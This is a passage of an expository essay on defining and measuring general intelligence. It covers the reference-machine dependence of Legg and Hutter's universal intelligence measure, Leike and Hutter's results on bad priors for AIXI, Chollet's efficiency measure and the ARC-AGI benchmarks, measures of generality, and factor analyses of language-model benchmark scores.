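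The theorem means that the choice of machine matters little for long-run prediction. If a sequence follows a fixed rule of K bits, the probabilities that Solomonoff's ideal predictor assigns to wrong continuations add up to at most 0.69K over the infinite sequence. If the rule is 20 bits longer on another machine, this limit rises by about 14, which is negligible over a million predictions but not over ten. Rathmanner and Hutter accept that for a short sequence, one can choose a machine that predicts any continuation. They propose lengthening the sequence by putting existing knowledge in front of it.

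The weights enter Υ directly, so there is no long run over which the constant could become negligible. An environment's weight is 2^(−K), so adding 20 bits to K divides the weight by 2^20, or about a million, and removing 20 bits multiplies it by the same factor. Twenty bits is also a low estimate, since an interpreter for an everyday programming language usually takes thousands of bits.

### Reversing three program lengths

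The earlier example had three environments with program lengths of 2, 4 and 7 bits. Suppose that on another machine the lengths are 7, 4 and 2 bits. The agents behave as before and earn the same rewards.

| Agent | Rewards in the three environments | Υ with lengths 2, 4, 7 | Υ with lengths 7, 4, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.182 | 0.061 |
| Specialist in the first environment | 1, 0, 0 | 0.250 | 0.008 |
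| Specialist in the third environment | 0, 0, 1 | 0.008 | 0.250 |
| Perfect in the second and third | 0, 1, 1 | 0.070 | 0.313 |

The generalist's new score is 0.6/128 + 0.5/16 + 0.1/4, or about 0.061. It used to score more than twenty times as much as the specialist in the third environment, and now it scores a quarter as much. Five of the six pairs of agents change order, though no program length has changed by more than five bits. The pair at the bottom of the table keeps its order because the agent that is perfect in two environments does at least as well as the specialist in every environment, so no positive weights could put the first agent behind.

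### A prior that makes AIXI obey

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the problem goes far beyond small examples. They studied how AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, depends on its prior, the weights it gives to environments before it has any experience. Data eventually correct a predictor's bad prior, because the predictor sees what happened whether or not it guessed right. But an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so if its prior makes some action look disastrous, it may never try that action and never learn that the prior was wrong.

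Their proof starts from any policy that a computer could follow, where a policy is a complete rule for choosing actions. It can be as stupid as one likes. They then define an environment ν (nu) that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture ξ (xi), the weighted combination of all the environments, for as long as the agent follows the policy. After the first deviation, ν pays nothing for ever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. Finally, they combine the two in a new mixture,

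ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small positive number.

This looks like cheating, but the new mixture satisfies the definition of a universal prior. The definition requires every environment to have a weight above zero and the weights to add up to no more than 1. In ξ′, every environment keeps at least ε/2 times its old weight, so none drops to zero, and the total is at most ½ + ε/2. The environment ν is itself a legitimate member of the collection, because a program can check whether the agent's actions match the policy. (Leike and Hutter use a slightly wider collection than Legg and Hutter did, so that it includes ξ. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the proof to collections that leave ξ out.)

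Suppose that ε is 0.02. Then ν has a weight of 0.5 and ξ a weight of 0.01. While AIXI obeys the policy, ν and ξ produce the same experience, so its observations cannot change their relative probabilities. For AIXI, ν remains 50 times as likely as ξ, with a probability of 0.9804 against 0.0196. If AIXI deviates, it expects no reward in ν and at most the maximum reward of 1 in ξ, so its expected reward is at most 0.0196. If it obeys, the reward is the same in both, so its expected reward is that of the policy in ξ. Obedience is therefore the only optimal choice as long as the policy's expected reward is more than 0.02.

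For example, if following the policy would earn 0.10 and some other course of action would earn 0.90 in ξ, AIXI values the alternative at only 0.9 × 0.0196, or about 0.018, and keeps following the policy. It will consider departing from the policy only when the reward it expects from following it is very low, and a smaller ε means that reward must be even lower. In a task that rewards each correctly predicted bit, the prior could make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than tossing a coin. This problem doesn't arise if AIXI values only the next reward, in which case it succeeds at predicting sequences.

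### What this does to the scores

Leike and Hutter draw three consequences for Υ. Each holds for any margin one chooses, however small.

- Some AIXIs score close to the minimum. Whatever reference machine one uses to measure Υ, some computable policy scores almost as low as possible on it. The construction above gives a prior that makes AIXI copy this policy for so many rounds that the rest hardly count.
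- Any particular AIXI scores close to zero on some version of the measure. Suppose that its first action is to press a left button. One can give a weight of 0.98 to an environment that pays nothing for ever after a left press and the maximum for ever after any other action, and divide the remaining 0.02 among all the environments. AIXI then scores at most 0.02, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.98.
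- Any computable policy, including doing nothing, comes close to the highest score that any agent can get under some prior.

That highest score may be low, since following a poor policy may bring little reward. But a cruder prior can guarantee even a poor policy a high score. If an environment that gives the maximum reward for following the policy has a weight of 0.98, the policy scores at least 0.98.

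AIXI still has the highest possible Υ if Υ uses the same prior as AIXI. Hutter had expected AIXI to be "universally optimal", but Leike argues that these results seriously challenge that claim. He calls AIXI a relative theory of intelligence because it depends on the choice of prior.

The proofs show that bad reference machines exist, but they don't show that an ordinary one would give absurd rankings. Depending on the choice of machine is also not a fault in itself, since Hibbard showed that a measure without any bias gives every agent the same score. But a defender of Υ needs a reason to prefer some machines to others.

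### Natural machines

Rathmanner and Hutter call a reference machine natural if it does not make arbitrary, intuitively complex strings look simple. They suggest the assembly language of an ordinary processor as a fairly unbiased choice. A programmer could invent a language in which one short command prints a particular long string, but that command, translated into assembly language, would have to contain the whole string.

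They propose to define a machine as "natural" if a short interpreter for it exists on a reference machine that everyone accepts. They admit that no such reference machine exists, and that choosing the most natural one for the purpose would be circular. They think the exact choice matters little, because complexities on any two natural machines would be nearly equal. That is reasonable for prediction, but a difference of five bits can be enough to reverse a ranking by Υ, as the three-environment example shows.

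Leike and Hutter consider requiring short interpreters in both directions, but object that this only moves the choice to another machine. Their figures also suggest that a limit on interpreter length would exclude machines that favour complicated policies but might admit machines that favour simple, stupid ones. The machine that makes AIXI obey a given policy needs about log₂(1/ε) extra bits to run the original machine's programs, or 6 bits when ε is 0.02. In the other direction, the interpreter has to describe the original machine, the policy and ε, which takes many bits if the policy is elaborate but few if the policy is to press the same button for ever.

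The limit works better against another of Leike and Hutter's constructions, which gives every policy the same score if the agent lives for a fixed number of rounds, m. On this machine, every program starts with m bits that scramble the agent's actions. All the scrambles count equally, so no action is better than any other. But running the original machine's programs then takes m extra bits, which is too many for a short translation if the agent lives for, say, a million rounds.

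Markus Müller (2010) tried to find natural machines without starting from one that everybody accepts. In his scheme, as Leike and Hutter describe it, a machine is more likely to simulate another if the interpreter it needs is shorter. Suppose someone moved at random from machine to machine with these probabilities. If the share of time spent on each machine settled to a fixed value, the shares would show which machines are natural. Müller found that no stable set of shares exists.

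Choosing the smallest universal machine raises a similar difficulty, because size also depends on how it is counted. A Turing machine can have fewer internal states if it uses more symbols, so the universal machine with the fewest states need not be the one with the fewest symbols.

Researchers could still agree on one machine by convention, as they agreed on the metre, and this would make their results comparable. The analogy is imperfect because changing the machine can change which of two agents scores higher, while switching from metres to feet never changes which of two people is taller.

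### The universe as the reference machine

In *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, Özkural (2015) proposes defining the complexity of a message as the volume of the smallest physical machine that can emit it, which removes the need to choose an abstract computer. The weight given to a message falls exponentially as this volume grows.

This replaces one choice with several others. Özkural also offers six alternatives to volume, based on the energy a machine uses or on its action (energy multiplied by time), some of which include the energy or action needed to build the machine. He does not show that they would all rank messages in the same order, and there is no obvious reason they should. Someone must also decide how steeply the weights fall with volume. He suggests a value but adds that a smaller one may be preferable for physical reasons.

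Özkural acknowledges that the universe is a very low-level computer and that science has no complete description of how it computes. For human-scale problems, one would have to supply a great deal of prior knowledge. According to him, Solomonoff found an objective machine of this kind and rejected it because it contained no prior information. Solomonoff thought a predictor needs some subjective knowledge to solve any problem of real complexity.

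The proposal is about predicting messages, so someone would still have to extend it to environments that respond to an agent. If that worked, the result would be a measure for agents in our universe. This is closer to Chollet's sense of universality than to Legg and Hutter's, which covers every computable environment.

### Would more exploration help?

AIXI stays obedient because it never tests the threat, so an obvious remedy is to make agents explore more. Leike discusses two such agents. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp explores whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, which gradually falls. A Thompson sampling agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the real one, and then picks again. Under suitable conditions, both eventually do as well as possible, at least on average, in every environment in the collection,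 whatever their priors.

The guarantee of eventual optimality is weak, because an agent can meet it even after making an irreversible mistake. If pressing the left button leads to permanent misery in one environment and permanent bliss in another, and pressing the right button does the opposite, no agent can know which to press first. An agent that chooses wrongly still counts as eventually optimal, because every action is equally good once misery is permanent. Leike also notes that such agents have to explore every trap in case there is something valuable in it, even when they know that exploring will probably do them great harm.

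Exploration therefore improves some agents, but Υ still depends on the choice of machine. The score counts reward from the first round, so an explorer's Υ depends on how much weight the machine gives to environments that punish exploring. On Leike and Hutter's machine, an agent that followed the policy those environments enforce would score higher than the explorer.

### Treating reward and punishment alike

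In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021), Samuel Alexander and Hutter allow negative rewards and consider machines on which every environment has the same complexity as its mirror image, the same environment with the sign of every reward flipped. An agent that ignores rewards behaves identically in both, so its gains in one cancel its losses in the other and its Υ is 0. An agent can also have a negative Υ.

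This gives the scale a natural midpoint and rules out some of the worst results. An agent that does nothing can no longer score near the top, because every environment that punishes activity has an equally weighted counterpart that rewards it.

Requiring the machine to be symmetric doesn't prevent misleading rankings of agents that respond to rewards. Suppose an agent presses the left button forever if its first reward is positive, and the right button forever if it is negative. A symmetric machine could give most of its weight to a game in which the first reward is positive and only the left button gives rewards afterwards, and to the mirror image of that game. The agent would play both perfectly and score close to the maximum, though it learns nothing after the first round.

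### One reward for every goal

Even on an agreed machine, Υ might not measure what people mean by intelligence. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, judges definitions of intelligence by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's four criteria for a scientific definition, which should be exact, fruitful, simple and similar to the everyday concept it replaces. Carnap thought one such definition could be more satisfactory than another, but that it made little sense to ask whether a definition was right. A definition may depart from ordinary usage if doing so benefits science. Zoologists, for example, replaced an older idea of fish, which included whales, with one that excludes them.

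Υ is more exact than the verbal definition it came from. Chen warns that words such as "broad" leave room for arbitrary interpretation, and the phrase "a wide range of environments" has the same weakness. Υ replaces that phrase with an exact weight for each environment, but only after someone has chosen a reference machine. Until then, the formula defines a family of measures. It is simple to write down and has been fruitful, since it has led to theorems, including the ones that count against it.

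It does less well on similarity to the everyday concept, partly because one reward stands for all of an agent's goals. Leike and Hutter describe a twin of AIXI that tries to get as little reward as possible. The twin must understand its environment and plan as well as AIXI does, since reversing the rewards would turn one task into the other. Yet it has the lowest possible Υ, below that of an agent that acts at random. Most people would call the twin perverse rather than stupid, but Υ measures how much reward an agent gets, so it can't distinguish an agent that is unable to get the reward from one that doesn't want it. Researchers who compare animals face the same problem when one group cares less about food than another.

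Legg and Hutter can reply that they meant to measure success at the goals an agent is rewarded for, not at its private goals. The reward can represent almost anything, and across all the environments it represents a vast range of goals. An agent with a high Υ would be good at whatever someone rewarded it for doing, which is useful to know about a machine.

The reply works less well for conflicting goals. A driver wants to arrive quickly and safely, and an environment can represent this only by fixing how much extra risk a minute saved is worth. Υ includes environments with many different trade-offs, but it gives more weight to those that are shorter to specify, and these aren't necessarily the ones people care about. If the driver gives safety absolute priority, so that no saving of time could justify any extra risk, however small, then no single reward with a finite maximum can represent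 the driver's preferences exactly.

### Computing time

Legg and Hutter chose to ignore how much computation an agent uses, so an agent that thinks for a billion years before every move gets the same Υ as one that makes the same moves immediately. This makes Υ a poor guide for choosing between two real systems when one needs a thousand times as much hardware as the other. Subtracting a penalty for computation would require another exchange rate, between reward and processor time.

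The weights in Υ also don't depend on how long an environment's program takes to run. Levin complexity, which Rathmanner and Hutter describe as a computable relative of Kolmogorov complexity, adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. A 20-bit program that runs for about a billion steps (2^30) has a total of 50, while a 40-bit program that finishes in 32 steps (2^5) has a total of 45, so the longer program counts as simpler. Weights based on Levin complexity would be easier to calculate and would favour environments that someone could run. But they would still depend on the choice of machine, which affects running times as well as program lengths.

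Limiting the agent's computation doesn't avoid the problem either. Hutter designed a version of AIXI, called AIXItl, that considers only programs of limited length and running time. It uses a program only if it finds a short proof that the program never overstates the reward it expects. Leike describes a reference machine that works like an ordinary one but also spends some time looking for a contradiction in arithmetic. If it found one, it would report an impossibly high expected reward. If arithmetic is consistent, it never finds one, and its outputs are the same as the ordinary machine's. But the consistency of arithmetic can't be proved from its own axioms, so AIXItl can't prove that any program never overstates its expected reward, and it rejects them all.

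### Which comparisons survive

If every computable environment counts and any reference machine is allowed, no ranking of agents holds for every machine. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in at least one. Take any two agents that respond differently to the same experience. One environment reproduces that experience, then gives the maximum reward for ever for the first agent's choice and nothing for any other. A second environment does the same for the second agent's choice. If the reference machine gives nearly all the weight to one of these environments, the agent rewarded there ranks higher.

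Once researchers choose a machine, every comparison has a definite answer, even if nobody can calculate it exactly. The rankings may also be sensible, as Legg and Joel Veness found when they tested several simple agents on one machine. But the results depend on the machine as well as the agents.

Between these extremes, some rankings would survive a switch to any machine within c bits of the first. Say agent A does better than agent B in some environments and worse in others. A's total is the sum of its leads over B, each multiplied by the weight of the environment, and B's total is the sum of its leads over A, weighted the same way. Changing the machine can shrink A's total by a factor of at most 2^c and enlarge B's by at most the same factor, so A is certain to stay ahead if its total is more than 2^(2c) times B's.

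In the three-environment example, the generalist's leads over the agent that specialises in the third environment add up to 0.6/4 + 0.5/16, or 0.181, while the specialist's only lead is 0.9/128, or 0.007. The ratio is about 26. A ratio above 16 is enough to preserve the ranking when lengths change by up to two bits, but the reversed lengths differed by five bits. If machines can differ by 20 bits, one agent's leads have to outweigh the other's by a factor of about a trillion to guarantee the ranking, and few interesting pairs of agents are likely to meet that condition.

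Rankings depend less on the choice of machine when researchers limit the environments. On a finite set of tasks, unlike the set of all computable environments, one agent can match or beat another on every task, and the choice of machine then can't reverse their order. Some differences in learning ability also hold for any machine if mistakes are never permanent. In some such environments, the agent can always return to earlier situations, and what happens next depends only on the current situation and action. Leike notes that an ideal learner eventually does as well as possible in these environments whatever its prior, provided that it considers only them and looks further and further ahead. Researchers can then, without choosing a machine, distinguish agents that eventually master every environment of this kind from agents that never do. But this standard ignores any finite delay, so an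 agent that learns in ten rounds and one that needs ten billion count as equally successful.

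## Tests that try to measure general ability directly

Even if researchers agree on a reference machine, nobody can calculate Υ exactly, so Legg and Joel Veness (2011) estimated it from a random sample of environments.

### Random programs as test questions

Their reference machine runs BF, a programming language with eight basic symbols. Valid BF programs are easy to generate at random, and each one serves as an environment. In every round, the program reads the agent's recent actions from a tape and writes a reward between −100 and 100, followed by an observation.

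Random sampling applies the weights automatically. When a computer writes programs one random bit at a time, each extra bit halves the chance of getting a particular program, just as it halves an environment's weight in Υ. The agent's average reward over the sample therefore estimates the weighted sum. In 1,280 draws, the programs for the earlier environments of 2, 4 and 7 bits would come up about 320, 80 and 10 times. The generalist earned 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 in them and would earn nothing on the other draws, so its total reward would be 192 + 40 + 1 = 233. Dividing by 1,280 gives an average of 0.182, the same as its Υ.

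The test counts every program that produces an environment, whereas Υ counts only the shortest. This avoids the search for the shortest program, which can take an enormous amount of computation. In an older test based on continuing sequences of symbols, finding the complexity of one 15-symbol program took more than two trillion program runs. Without that search, Legg and Veness don't know how complex a given environment is. They also discarded programs that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a round, about a tenth of the total, because some would never have stopped. They ran each program twice, the second time with every reward reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

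They tested six agents. In trials of 100,000 rounds, the scores put them in this order, from lowest to highest:

| Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|
| Random | At random |
| Freq | Tracks the average reward for each action and ignores observations |
| Q(0) | Learns how valuable each action is after each observation |
| Q(λ) | Does the same, but also credits earlier actions for a later reward |
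| HLQ(λ) | Works like Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | Approximates AIXI by modelling the environment and simulating possible futures |

This is the order Legg and Veness expected. Letting MC-AIXI plan more also raised its score steadily, while a longer memory helped only up to a point. But MC-AIXI lost its lead in shorter trials, because its complicated model takes a long time to learn.

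The results stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed details of the machine, such as how many symbols it used. But these were all variations on a single machine, BF. They note that a machine resembling Lisp, a language built around lists, would favour agents that handle lists well, and they didn't test such a machine. They describe their result as "one data point" and take some hope from BF being the first machine they tried.

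That hope is reasonable, since the experiment shows that a simple machine doesn't have to produce the absurd rankings that Leike and Hutter later proved possible. But all the agents except the random one were general-purpose learners, and Legg and Veness gave most of them the settings that scored best on the test. They also judged the test by whether it confirmed the order they expected, which doesn't help anyone interpret a surprising result.

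### People against a simple algorithm

Such a result appeared the same year, in an experiment based on an earlier proposal. In *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010), José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe had designed an "anytime test" for any person, animal or machine, however fast or intelligent. It starts with simple environments and little time, then adjusts the difficulty to the subject's performance, because a subject who gets everything right or everything wrong reveals little about its level. The tester can stop at any time and still have a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test lasts.

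Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues (2011) gave a simplified version of the test to people and to Q-learning, a standard algorithm of the same kind as Q(0), and found that the people did no better. Each environment had three, six or nine randomly connected states, and the rewards and punishments moved among the states along a fixed random path.

Few would conclude that Q-learning is as intelligent as a person. It keeps a table with an entry for each action in each state. An environment with nine states and a few actions needs only a few dozen entries, and the algorithm never loses one. But a situation with just 30 yes-or-no features can take more than a billion forms, too many to learn one at a time. People manage such situations by using what they know about objects, other people and language, but none of this helps with a random pattern. Legg and Veness suspect the random patterns suited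 algorithms better than humans.

LeCun might instead read the result as evidence that people are less general than they think. The scores are consistent with both readings. There would be little point in giving a universal test if its results could never contradict intuition, so its designers need some other evidence that it works. IQ tests have such evidence because they predict school results, but scores in random nine-state worlds have no comparable record of predicting anything. The experiment doesn't refute Υ either, because these environments are a tiny and unrepresentative part of the range Υ covers.

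### Chollet's measure of learning efficiency

Chollet gave up the aim of universality in 2019 and tried to measure how efficiently a system learns over a stated range of tasks. For a single task and a fixed level of skill, a simplified version of his formula is

efficiency = generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience).

Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that goes beyond the simplest explanation of the training examples. Prior knowledge is the share of the solution that the system had from the start, and experience is the relevant information it gained in training. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. One starts with prior knowledge of 0.1 and needs experience of 0.2, so its efficiency is 0.6/(0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The other starts with 0.5 and needs 0.7, so its efficiency is 0.6/(0.5 + 0.7) = 0.5. If the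 training examples already contain the whole solution, as they do for a lookup table, the generalisation difficulty and the efficiency are both zero.

The full formula averages this over all the tasks in the range, giving more weight to tasks someone considers more valuable. It measures each quantity in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate it exactly. Like Υ, it depends on a reference machine and a choice of weights.

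Partly for fairness, Chollet restricts the range to tasks that rely on human-like knowledge. A tester who doesn't know what a system started with can't tell fast learning from prior knowledge. Nobody can remove a person's inborn knowledge, so Chollet proposes that tests should require only this knowledge and that developers should be free to build it into their machines. He takes his list of inborn knowledge from developmental psychology, especially the work of Elizabeth Spelke. It includes simple counting, basic geometry, and the ideas that objects persist and move as wholes and that some things pursue goals. It leaves out language and facts about the world, which people must learn.

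He also thinks that a test of intelligence without any restriction would make little sense. All learners are better suited to some tasks than others, and human intelligence is the only broad intelligence we know well enough to use as a reference. In the contest with Q-learning, for example, people gained nothing from their inborn knowledge. But his approach can't rank an octopus against a chess program, or any mind whose strengths lie outside the human range.

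### Three versions of ARC-AGI

In 2019 Chollet turned these ideas into a benchmark of visual puzzles, which *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes as a test of fluid intelligence. As Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) explains, each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same unknown rule turns one grid into the other. The rule might be to let the objects fall as if under gravity, or to erase everything but the largest shape. The system has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

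The small number of examples limits experience, and the grids require little beyond Chollet's list of inborn knowledge. Each puzzle has a new rule, so memorised answers should not help. But the score is just the percentage of puzzles solved. Chollet's formula also includes how much a system knew beforehand and how many similar puzzles its developers had trained it on, and the score measures neither.

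Language models did very poorly on these puzzles for years. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2024), Chollet said scores had risen from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7% in December 2024, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet called this a surprising and important leap, but noted that o3 had trained on the benchmark's public training puzzles. By 2026 leading models could solve nearly all of the original puzzles.

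ARC-AGI-2 (2025) kept the format and made the puzzles harder, though people could still solve all of them without training. In that year's competition, 1,455 teams entered and the best system solved 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. Much larger commercial models, with far higher budgets available per puzzle, later scored well above this. Chollet still doubted that size was enough, and said in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025) that large-scale pretraining had stopped improving true generalisation. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports his complaint that the focus on ever-larger models had blurred the distinction between memorised skill and general intelligence.

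ARC-AGI-3 (2026) replaced the puzzles with simple games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal, learn the rules and plan. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions this takes compared with people. Chollet co-founded the non-profit ARC Prize to run the benchmark. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* links counting actions directly to his definition of intelligence, because a player that learns faster should waste fewer of them.

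At its release in March 2026, the best system was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.50%, according to R&D World. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and 99.9% for the same model with different software around it. ARC Prize's standard software lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The alternative, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning the model did:

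| Reasoning effort | Standard software | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, more reasoning made hardly any difference. Much of what held Astra back under the standard software was therefore its memory of earlier moves, not its ability to work out the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that similar changes had also raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

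In Legg and Hutter's terms, Astra with notes and Astra with preserved reasoning are two different agents, so neither score is wrong. But comparing two models requires the same software for both. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard software. With that software, Astra scored 62.7%, still a huge improvement. Astra's scores were the highest as of mid-October 2026. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 18 November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

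Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, said in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that the model had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, which means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person gets full marks. In one game, 2 of 12 testers completed every level, and in another, 9 of 13 did. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI benefits from a low figure, but the results for individual games make it plausible.

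### General ability or one more task?

Systems with very different ranges of ability can get similar scores on ARC. Cognizant trained a small model from scratch on ARC puzzles alone. Training the model and producing its answers took a little over four hours on one processor. Cognizant reports that the model solved about 76% of the original benchmark's public evaluation puzzles. That is close to o3's first score, though o3 was tested on a different set. Unlike Cognizant's model, o3 could also write programs and answer questions about history.

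Chollet's definition can explain this. Cognizant designed the model around the two-dimensional layout of the grids and expanded the training set with altered copies of the puzzles, so it had a great deal of prior knowledge and relevant experience. Under his formula, both would lower the model's measured intelligence, but the benchmark score doesn't adjust for either. The model solved only about 17% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. This suggests that its skill was partly specific to the original puzzles, although the newer ones are harder for other systems too.

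Astra is not narrow in the same way, but the rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months could mean either that models have become much better at learning unfamiliar games or that developers have learned what this type of game requires. The test games were not public, which rules out simple memorisation, but developers could practise on public games of the same type. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that some independent researchers attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation. A better check would be to give the same model a new kind of test that its developers had never seen. If it had become a better learner in general, it should do well on that test too.

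A low score on ARC-AGI is more informative than a high one. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. A system clearly lacks this ability if it can't learn games that most people can, but a system that learns them may still fail at other tasks. R&D World notes that the games are bounded and deterministic, so an action always has the same result in the same situation. The Next Web reported that ARC Prize was "not claiming that [Astra] is AGI", although OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on Astra as the model that created AGI.

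In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) object that ARC scores do not reliably predict which models people prefer or which do best at practical tasks such as extracting information from text. This is a fair objection to treating the score as a summary of what a model can do, but a weaker one to the test itself, since a system could learn new rules quickly without yet being useful, much like Legg and Hutter's young child. Dhar and colleagues would instead measure average performance over a representative collection of tasks. But someone has to decide what the collection should represent, so they still face the problem of choosing weights.

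### Separating generality from capability

An average also doesn't measure how general an agent is. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' two agents had the same average but differed in generality. To measure generality separately, the researchers plot an agent's success rate against task difficulty. The area under the curve is the agent's capability. The more sharply the curve falls from nearly complete success to nearly complete failure, the more general the agent is.

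Suppose there are ten kinds of task, each with difficulty levels from 1 to 10, and that an agent that can solve one level of a task can also solve all the easier ones. The agent's capability is the average of the highest levels it reaches in the ten kinds. Its generality is the reciprocal of the standard deviation of those levels, so the more uneven the levels are, the less general the agent is.

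| Agent | Highest level reached | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 in every kind | 5 | 0 | Unlimited |
| B | 10 in five kinds, 0 in the rest | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| C | 8 in every kind | 8 | 0 | Unlimited |
| D | 10 in five kinds, 4 in the rest | 7 | 3 | 0.33 |

A and B are equally capable, but A is far more general. D is more capable than A but less general. C is more capable than A and equally general, because each succeeds at everything up to its own limit. Dhar and colleagues adopt the same idea, but their formula measures how widely an agent's successes are spread over levels of difficulty. By that formula, C would be less general than A just because C also solves harder problems.

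A tester can calculate these measures for a single agent, which is not possible with g. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied them to humans, other animals and AI systems and found that some agents were highly capable despite being very specialised. They rarely found that more capable groups were less general, although Spearman's law of diminishing returns might lead one to expect this.

This kind of generality differs slightly from breadth. An agent that solved a random half of the problems at every level, in all ten kinds of task, would have the same curve as B. It would have some success in every kind of task, but a problem's difficulty would not help predict whether the agent could solve it.

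The capability scores also depend on the scale of difficulty. If each level above 5 counted as two steps instead of one, B's capability would rise to 7.5 while A's stayed at 5, breaking the tie. One could define a problem's difficulty by how many people fail it, but this would again make humans the reference, and problems that are hard for people may be easy for machines. Defining difficulty by the resources a solution requires avoids this, but then someone has to choose which resources to count and how to count them.

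The difficulty scale matters because AI systems perform so unevenly across tasks. According to Infobae, OpenAI reported that its agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs without human help, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. If these tasks are equally difficult, the agents are far from general. If writing the code is much harder than monitoring, the same percentages could come from an agent that is reliable up to a certain difficulty and fails beyond it.

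## AI benchmark scores: one factor or several

A factor analysis of AI systems uses the same kind of table as a factor analysis of people, with models in the rows instead of people and benchmarks in the columns instead of tests. But Krakauer points out that developers design each model to improve on earlier ones, so early models are bad at everything and late ones good at everything, which raises the correlations. Many entries on public leaderboards are also near copies of one another. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, note that a few base models account for a large number of retrained, merged or compressed versions. A sample of thousands of models therefore contains far fewer independent cases, and the most copied families influence the result most.

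### A stronger general factor than in people

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and removed near duplicates until 591 were left. They used 12 tests of commonsense reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge of subjects such as law and health. All 66 correlations between pairs of tests were positive, averaging 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 in human test batteries. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance.

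Part of the difference from humans comes from measurement. Half of the tests had more than about 300 questions, and a language model doesn't get tired, so the scores contained little error. But even among the six shortest tests, which had no more than 53 questions each, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also all verbal. The verbal parts of the Wechsler scales correlate at 0.55 to 0.60, so similar content explains some of the gap. The models' wide range of ability probably contributed too. Some did little better than guessing on the history tests while others got most of the questions right, and a wide range strengthens correlations, as when researchers compare apes with lemurs.

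Ilić and Gignac expected separate factors for reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge below a general factor. That statistical model gave impossible results, including negative variances, so they settled on a general factor and one weaker factor for knowledge and reading. Their three measures of specialised knowledge correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so an AI model's score on law and ethics closely predicted its score on health.

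They did not claim to have found general intelligence. Gignac had argued elsewhere that language models may show achievement, meaning expertise gained from training, rather than intelligence, because a test of intelligence requires problems new to the test-taker. Krakauer says their study concluded in favour of achievement, but it left the question open. The correlations could hardly have settled it, since a model that had learned more from its training data would do better on most tests whether or not it could solve new problems.

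### Is the general factor just model size?

Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a language model's number of parameters, the values set during training, and its score on the general factor. Scores rose most steeply below about 10 billion parameters. They compared this correlation to the link between neuron density and cognitive ability in animals.

Kearns (2025) draws a more sceptical conclusion in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. He analysed 4,395 models on 19 sets of multiple-choice problems, which included spotting sarcasm, tracking objects as they change places and working out dates. The average correlation between scores on different sets was 0.64. He then used each model's size to predict its score on each set, and correlated the differences between actual and predicted scores. The average correlation fell to 0.48, so models that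 did better than expected for their size on one set still tended to do so on others.

In an ordinary factor analysis of the same scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained. Model size predicted about 47% of the variation in this factor. Kearns then fitted a statistical model that included size and allowed for scores levelling off near chance and near 100%. This produced three substantial factors instead of one dominant one, with shares of 41%, 36% and 14%. He concludes that the general factor is a stand-in for size and that including size shows it to be "illusory".

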